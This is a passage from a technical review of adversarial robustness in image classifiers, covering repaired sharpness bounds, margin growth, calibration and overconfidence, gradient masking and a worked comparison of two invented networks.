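Opazo's repair keeps the slope and replaces relative sharpness with a quantity that the shift does not affect. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and $D$ the largest distance between any two rows of $W$. For any change $d$ in the features,

$$L(\mathbf{h}+d) - L(\mathbf{h}) \le \|g\|\,\|d\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2$$

The second term comes from the link between curvature and variance. Along any direction of length 1, the curvature of the loss is the variance of a number that depends on the class and varies by at most $D$. Such a variance is never more than $D^2/4$. Solving for the distance gives

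$$\rho = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\|g\| + \sqrt{\|g\|^2 + D^2\varepsilon/2}}$$

In the counterexample, the repaired bound on the rise in loss is 0.00232, almost exactly the true value. The guaranteed distance for a tolerance of 0.0001 shrinks from 0.030 to 0.00043.

The repaired formula also avoids the quadratic model's error of inflating the guarantee as the logits grow. For the linear classifier with a point at distance 2 from the boundary, and with the slack as the tolerance, it gives 1.70 for a slope of 1 and 0.47 for a slope of 5. Both values are below the true distance, and the guarantee now weakens as the logits are scaled up.

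Opazo tested the two approaches on the features of 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images in each of five trained ResNets. Opazo moved each feature vector by a given fraction of its length in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The last two columns are medians.

| Relative change in features | Loss rose more than curvature term | Missing slope term ÷ curvature term | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise |
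|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38.0 |

The repaired bound held in every case but became loose for larger changes. For a tolerated loss increase of 0.10, the distance based on curvature alone was too large for 24.4% of the images.

This comparison uses only the curvature term of the original bound by Walter and colleagues. It omits their third-order term, which can be very large for a real network and might have covered some of the observed increases. The refutation therefore rests on the three-example dataset, while the ResNet results show that the missing slope is too large to ignore in practice. The test also measures distances only in feature space, and converting them to distances between images would require the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers.

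### What the criticism leaves standing

Opazo's objections do not affect Walter and colleagues' experiments, because the measurements of the uncanny valley, the basins and the false robustness of rescaled networks do not depend on the bound. Their formula for relative sharpness remains correct for the quantity they define, and still explains why sharpness peaks at the decision boundary and disappears in confident regions. The translation from images to features to weights is also sound, provided the slope stays in the expansion.

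Low relative sharpness at a minimum is not enough to guarantee a safe distance. The slope has to be small too, as the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues suggested for input curvature. The repaired bound uses $D^2/4$, a limit on curvature anywhere in feature space, rather than the sharpness at the image. A bound that took local flatness into account would also have to limit how quickly the curvature can grow nearby, and it grows quickly when confident predictions approach the boundary.

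A small slope and low sharpness together keep the loss nearly constant over some short distance, so a corrected form of local robustness holds. But that distance can be much shorter than an adversarial perturbation. For example, the ResNet-18 with its last layer scaled up by 100 has almost no slope or curvature at most clean images, yet it still misclassifies the adversarial examples made for the original network.

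## When a large margin shows overconfidence rather than robustness

Multiplying a network's last layer by 100 enlarges its margins, but ordinary training also keeps enlarging them, even after the network classifies every training image correctly. A large margin can therefore be a sign of long training rather than a distant decision boundary.

### Margin growth after the last training error

Kanai and colleagues analysed an idealized case in which training moves the logits of a single image directly, in very small steps. All $K$ logits start at zero. After training time $t$, the true margin $m$ satisfies

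$$e^m + (K-1)\,m = Kt + 1$$

With ten classes, the margin reaches 5 at time 19, 10 at time 2,212 and 15 at about time 327,000. It grows roughly like the logarithm of training time, so its growth slows but never stops.

A network can lower the loss on correctly classified images by moving the decision boundary away from them or by making the probabilities change more steeply at the boundary. Wang and Loog found that networks with softmax tended to make the probabilities steeper on small two-dimensional datasets. The probabilities then quickly approached 1, and the images stopped contributing to the gradient. A badly placed boundary therefore hardly moved in later training.

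The same happens in the linear classifiers that Wu and Yu studied. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the direction of the weight vector $w$ settles while its length keeps growing. From then on, training enlarges the logit margins but hardly moves the boundary.

Margins can keep growing under adversarial training too. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study logistic regression against an attacker who may change every input value by up to $c$. With labels $y$ of 1 or −1, the loss is

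$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x + c\|w\|_1}\big)$$

The attacker can reduce the margin by at most $c\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The exponent is therefore minus the robust margin. If the robust margin is positive for every training example, doubling the weights doubles all the robust margins and lowers the loss. Feng and Paudice prove that the weights grow at least logarithmically with the number of training steps, for any constant step size.

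Adversarial training changes the direction of the weights. In one of their examples, two points of the same class lie at $(0.5, 0.25)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$, and $c = 0.25$. Ordinary training leads to weights along $(2,1)$ and adversarial training to weights along $(1,0)$. If both weight vectors have length 1, the first point has a margin of 0.56 after ordinary training and 0.50 after adversarial training. Its $\ell_\infty$ distance from the boundary is 0.42 after ordinary training and 0.50 after adversarial training. The classifier with the larger margin is easier to attack, even though both weight vectors have the same length.

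### Confidence on test images

Growing logits do no harm on images the network gets right, but they make it more confident in its mistakes. Suppose a two-class network is right on 73% of test images and has the same predicted margin on every test image. If that margin rises from 1 to 5, the test loss rises from 0.58 to 1.36, although the network makes the same mistakes.

Guo and colleagues also found that, late in training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was gaining accuracy at the expense of realistic probabilities. A standard 110-layer ResNet had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a 5-layer network. Greater depth and width, batch normalization and weaker weight decay were all associated with higher ECE, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causation.

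This result dates from 2017, and recent papers disagree about current networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that the more accurate models in a broad collection of ImageNet classifiers tended to have lower calibration error. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite in a set that included both older models and the newer ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. Lower classification error there was correlated with higher ECE, whether ECE was computed with 25 or 50 bins.

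The choice of models probably explains much of the disagreement. *Beyond Accuracy* also failed to reproduce the trend with two of the networks that Guo and colleagues had used, a ResNet-152 with an ECE of 0.05 and a slightly less accurate DenseNet-161 with 0.06. But Guo and colleagues had measured similar ECEs for these architectures on ImageNet, 0.055 and 0.063. Their evidence that larger networks are worse calibrated came from varying the depth and width of one type of network on CIFAR-100. Large size or high accuracy is therefore not enough to conclude that a modern classifier is overconfident. Nor is a high ECE, because ECE also counts underconfidence.

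### Smaller logit gaps in robust networks

Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) found in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* that adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, shrinks their margins. A larger margin therefore doesn't always mean more robustness. They trained ResNet-18 networks with and without adversarial examples, using three random starts for each method, and compared the networks' prediction margins (the "logit gap"). Their adversarial examples had an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255, and they tested the networks with the first two attacks in AutoAttack.

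| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 74.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 49.1% | 19.3% |

The ordinary networks had large margins, spread almost symmetrically around their average. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the most common margin was close to zero and few exceeded 5. The networks that resist attacks therefore have smaller margins, which seems paradoxical.

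Part of the explanation is that adversarial training penalizes large logits. Suppose the strongest attack leaves 60% of the training images with a true margin of $s$ and the other 40% with a margin of $-s$, where $s$ is the scale of the logits. The average cross-entropy is lowest at $s = \ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.4. If the network could classify 99% of the attacked images correctly, the best scale would be about 4.6. With no errors, there would be no best scale, and the logits would keep growing, as in the theorem of Feng and Paudice. Consistent with this, Seguin and colleagues also observed that late in adversarial training, when a network overfits the attacked training images, its gaps on training images become large and nearly symmetric, while its gaps on test images stay small.

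Seguin and colleagues' claim that small gaps are necessary for robust responses overall cannot be literally true, because multiplying a robust network's logits by ten enlarges every gap without changing any decision. The late-stage networks in their study also stayed robust while the gaps on training images grew.

Small gaps between logits are not enough to make a network robust either. Seguin and colleagues trained new networks on clean images to reproduce the logits of a teacher network. With an adversarially trained teacher, the new network had 30.4% robust accuracy. They then kept that teacher's logit values for each image but reassigned them to match an ordinary network's ranking of the classes. The resulting network had 87.9% clean accuracy but no robust accuracy, even though its training targets had the small gaps of a robust network.

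Ordinary and robust networks also differ in which images they classify most confidently. Seguin and colleagues ranked the images in each class by confidence. For 11.8% of the images, the ranks from an ordinary and a robust network differed by more than half the length of the ranking, compared with about 1.1% for two robust networks. The robust networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by a constant can give it the same average gap as a robust network, but not the same ranking.

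### Less overconfident but not always better calibrated

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, pairing each of 71 robust models from RobustBench with a normally trained network of the same architecture. They measured overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions. By this measure, the robust models were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images.

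Under a PGD attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were, on average, more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Grabinski and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated correct from wrong predictions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one of the ordinary networks, an 18-layer ResNet, the AUROC was 0.90 on clean images and 0.09 under PGD. For an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, it was slightly lower on clean images, at 0.85, but 0.96 under PGD.

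A network can have low confidence without being robust. Two robust models in the collection were far less confident than the rest, but so were their ordinary counterparts, so the architecture rather than adversarial training kept confidence low. One architecture normalizes the features and the weights of the last layer, which limits the size of the logits however the network is trained. The other combines three networks.

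Grabinski and colleagues also stress that robust models are not always better calibrated on clean images. Let $o$ be the average confidence on wrong predictions and $u$ the average shortfall from full confidence on correct ones. They use the inequality

$$\text{ECE} \ge \big|\,o\,P(\text{wrong}) - u\,P(\text{right})\,\big|$$

An ordinary network with 95% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.80 when wrong and 0.99 when right would have an ECE of at least 0.03. A robust network with 85% accuracy and an average confidence of 0.50 when wrong and 0.75 when right would be less overconfident, but its ECE would be at least 0.14 because its confidence in correct predictions is too low.

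*Beyond Accuracy* repeated part of the comparison on ImageNet. On three architectures that Grabinski and colleagues had used, ordinary networks had an average ECE of 0.27 and robust ones 0.09. But across a broader set of models, adversarial training made calibration worse. The first result may depend heavily on the choice of ordinary networks, because an ECE of 0.27 is unusually high, more than five times that of the ResNet-152 in the same study.

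### Calibration of easily attacked images

Within a single ordinary network, overconfidence is concentrated among the images closest to the decision boundary. In *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) used an $\ell_2$ attack to estimate the input margin of every test image in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They sorted each test set into ten equal groups, from the most easily attacked to the most robust, and compared accuracy with average confidence in each group.

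Both accuracy and confidence rose with the input margin. Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group, but the gap was generally largest among the easily attacked images and close to zero among the most robust ones. The network's confidence thus falls near the boundary, but not as much as its accuracy does. On ImageNet, however, the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated, which Qin and colleagues suggest may be due to a larger training set and less overfitting.

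Even a network that is perfectly calibrated overall could show some of this pattern. Among images with the same confidence, those closer to the boundary are probably wrong more often, so the network would look overconfident on some input-margin groups and underconfident on others. But Qin and colleagues found no underconfident groups.

They also trained five copies of each network from scratch. The predicted probabilities varied much more between copies for easily attacked images, which is another sign that a single copy's high confidence on those images is unreliable.

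Qin and colleagues used the finding to improve label smoothing. Their method lowers the target probability most for training images that are easy to attack. The amount depends on how overconfident the network is on similar held-out images. This gave better calibration than earlier forms of label smoothing, especially on images unlike the training data. They could not use confidence to choose which training images needed the most smoothing, because the network was almost 100% confident about nearly all of them. Margins on training images are therefore a poor way to identify fragile decisions.

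### How large logits can hide adversarial examples

Large margins can also cause the attack used to measure robustness to fail. The gradient of the cross-entropy can round to zero, as it did in the network that Walter and colleagues scaled up by 100. PGD then has no direction to follow and leaves the image where it started, so the evaluation counts the image as robust.

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, produced large margins without robustness. They trained a network with its logits divided by a large constant, such as 100, before softmax, then removed the constant. To reach the same confidence during training, the network had to learn logits about 100 times as large. Without the constant, its probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1, and the standard attacks of the time made little progress. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*,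 Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked the logits directly instead of the cross-entropy and found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

Small logits can also give a false impression of robustness, as they did with adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method that trains a network to give similar logits to a clean image and its attacked version. Its designers reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a strong attack, but Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) lowered this to 0.6% by running the attack for many more steps. Mosbach and colleagues (2019) studied two simpler methods from the same proposal, including logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits, and concluded that both mainly made adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find. Seguin and colleagues cite similar findings for label smoothing. Penalizing large logits removes one cause of masking, but the loss can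 still have a shape that hinders gradient-based attacks.

AutoAttack addresses the problem of scale by running PGD with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), as well as the cross-entropy:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{k\neq y} z_k}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the panda logits 5, 3 and 0, the DLR is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the DLR is still −0.4, and the directions in which the attack can raise it are also unchanged. The prediction changes when the DLR rises above zero. AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses no gradients, because a loss that ignores scale cannot reveal every kind of masking.

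### When a larger margin does mean more robustness

Within one robust network, where every image shares the same logit scale, a larger margin still tends to identify the more robust image, although it does not identify the more robust of two networks. In the adversarially trained networks of Seguin and colleagues, images with larger gaps were much more likely to survive an attack, which agrees with the margin consistency that Ngnawé and colleagues found in most robust networks. In the ordinary networks of Seguin and colleagues, no image survived, whatever its gap.

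A positive robust margin means that no permitted perturbation changes the correct prediction, which is the definition of robustness. The size of the margin depends on the scale of the logits, but its sign does not, so a robust margin of 10 in one network gives no more protection within the tested distance than a robust margin of 0.1 in another. Researchers usually estimate the robust margin with an attack, and if the attack stalls, the margin looks larger than it is.

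Enlarging the right margins during training can improve robustness as well. Kanai and colleagues designed a method called SOVR, which adversarially trains a network with a different loss on images whose margins are small under attack. This *one-vs-the-rest loss* is

$$-z_y + \sum_k \ln(1+e^{z_k})$$

In an idealized case, the new loss used in SOVR eventually produces margins twice as large as cross-entropy does. SOVR applies this loss only to difficult images and keeps cross-entropy for the rest, so it changes the margins relative to each other, whereas doubling every margin could merely change their scale. Under AutoAttack, SOVR outperformed ordinary adversarial training and several methods that give difficult images more weight, which is better evidence of a real gain than the larger margins are.

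### Four checks on two invented networks

Suppose we test two networks that sort images into two classes, each on 1,000 held-out images. Network A, which received ordinary training, has a predicted margin of 15 on 800 images and classifies 760 of them correctly. It has a margin of 5 on the other 200 and classifies 146 of them correctly. Network B, which received adversarial training, has a margin of 3 on 500 images and classifies 475 of them correctly. It has a margin of 1 on the other 500 and classifies 365 of them correctly.

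On average, A's predicted margin is 13 and B's is 2. Four checks help to decide whether A's lead means anything:

| Measurement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.6% | 84.0% |
| Average predicted margin | 13 | 2 |
| The same after fitting a temperature | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Average confidence on wrong predictions | 99.6% | 76.6% |
| Linearised $\ell_\infty$ distance, larger-margin images | 3/255 | 12/255 |
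| True margin under attack at 8/255, larger-margin images | −30 | 0.6 |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 0% | 47.5% |

*Temperature scaling* divides all the logits by one constant $T$, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on held-out images. It changes the confidence but none of the predictions. Guo and colleagues report that it lowered ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends looking at models both with and without it, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration. In the example, $T$ is about 5 for A and 1 for B. After scaling, A's margins are roughly 3 and 1, the same as B's, and its average lead shrinks from 11 to 0.6. The remaining lead reflects A's higher clean accuracy. A fitted temperature removes differences in scale but contains no information about attacks.

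Network A is almost certain about all 94 of its wrong predictions, while B's confidence drops noticeably when it is wrong. Checking confidence on wrong predictions requires labels, but no gradients or attacks. It also detects problems that don't appear on training images, such as the high test ECE of the networks that Morosini and colleagues trained with Muon.

Dividing a network's margin by its local rate of change gives an estimate of how far an attacker must change the image to alter the prediction. Suppose that A has a margin of 15, which falls by 5 for every 1/255 that an attacker may change each pixel value, and B has a margin of 3, which falls by 0.25. The estimated distances are 3/255 for A and 12/255 for B, so B appears more robust despite its smaller margin. Rescaling the logits does not affect these distances because it changes the margin and its rate by the same factor. These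 linear estimates will be too large if the margin falls faster a short way from the image, so the networks still need to be tested with an attack.

If the margins kept falling at the same rates, an attack of size 8/255 would lower A's larger margin from 15 to −25 and B's from 3 to 1. Suppose that real attacks lower them to −30 and 0.6 instead, because the rates increase along the way, and that these attacks overturn every correct prediction that started with a smaller margin. B then keeps the 475 correct predictions that started with a margin of 3, while A keeps none.

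Overconfidence and robustness are separate properties, so a network can have both. Multiplying B's logits by five raises its average margin to 10 and its confidence on wrong predictions to 99.4%. The check on wrong predictions now correctly shows that B is overconfident, but its robust accuracy is still 47.5%. The fitted temperature rises to 5, and dividing the logits by it restores the original margins.

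Multiplying A's logits by 50 raises its margins to 750 and 250. PGD on the cross-entropy then stalls in 32-bit arithmetic, so the measured robust accuracy is 90.6%, the same as the clean accuracy. An attack that lowers the margin directly still shows that the true robust accuracy is 0%.
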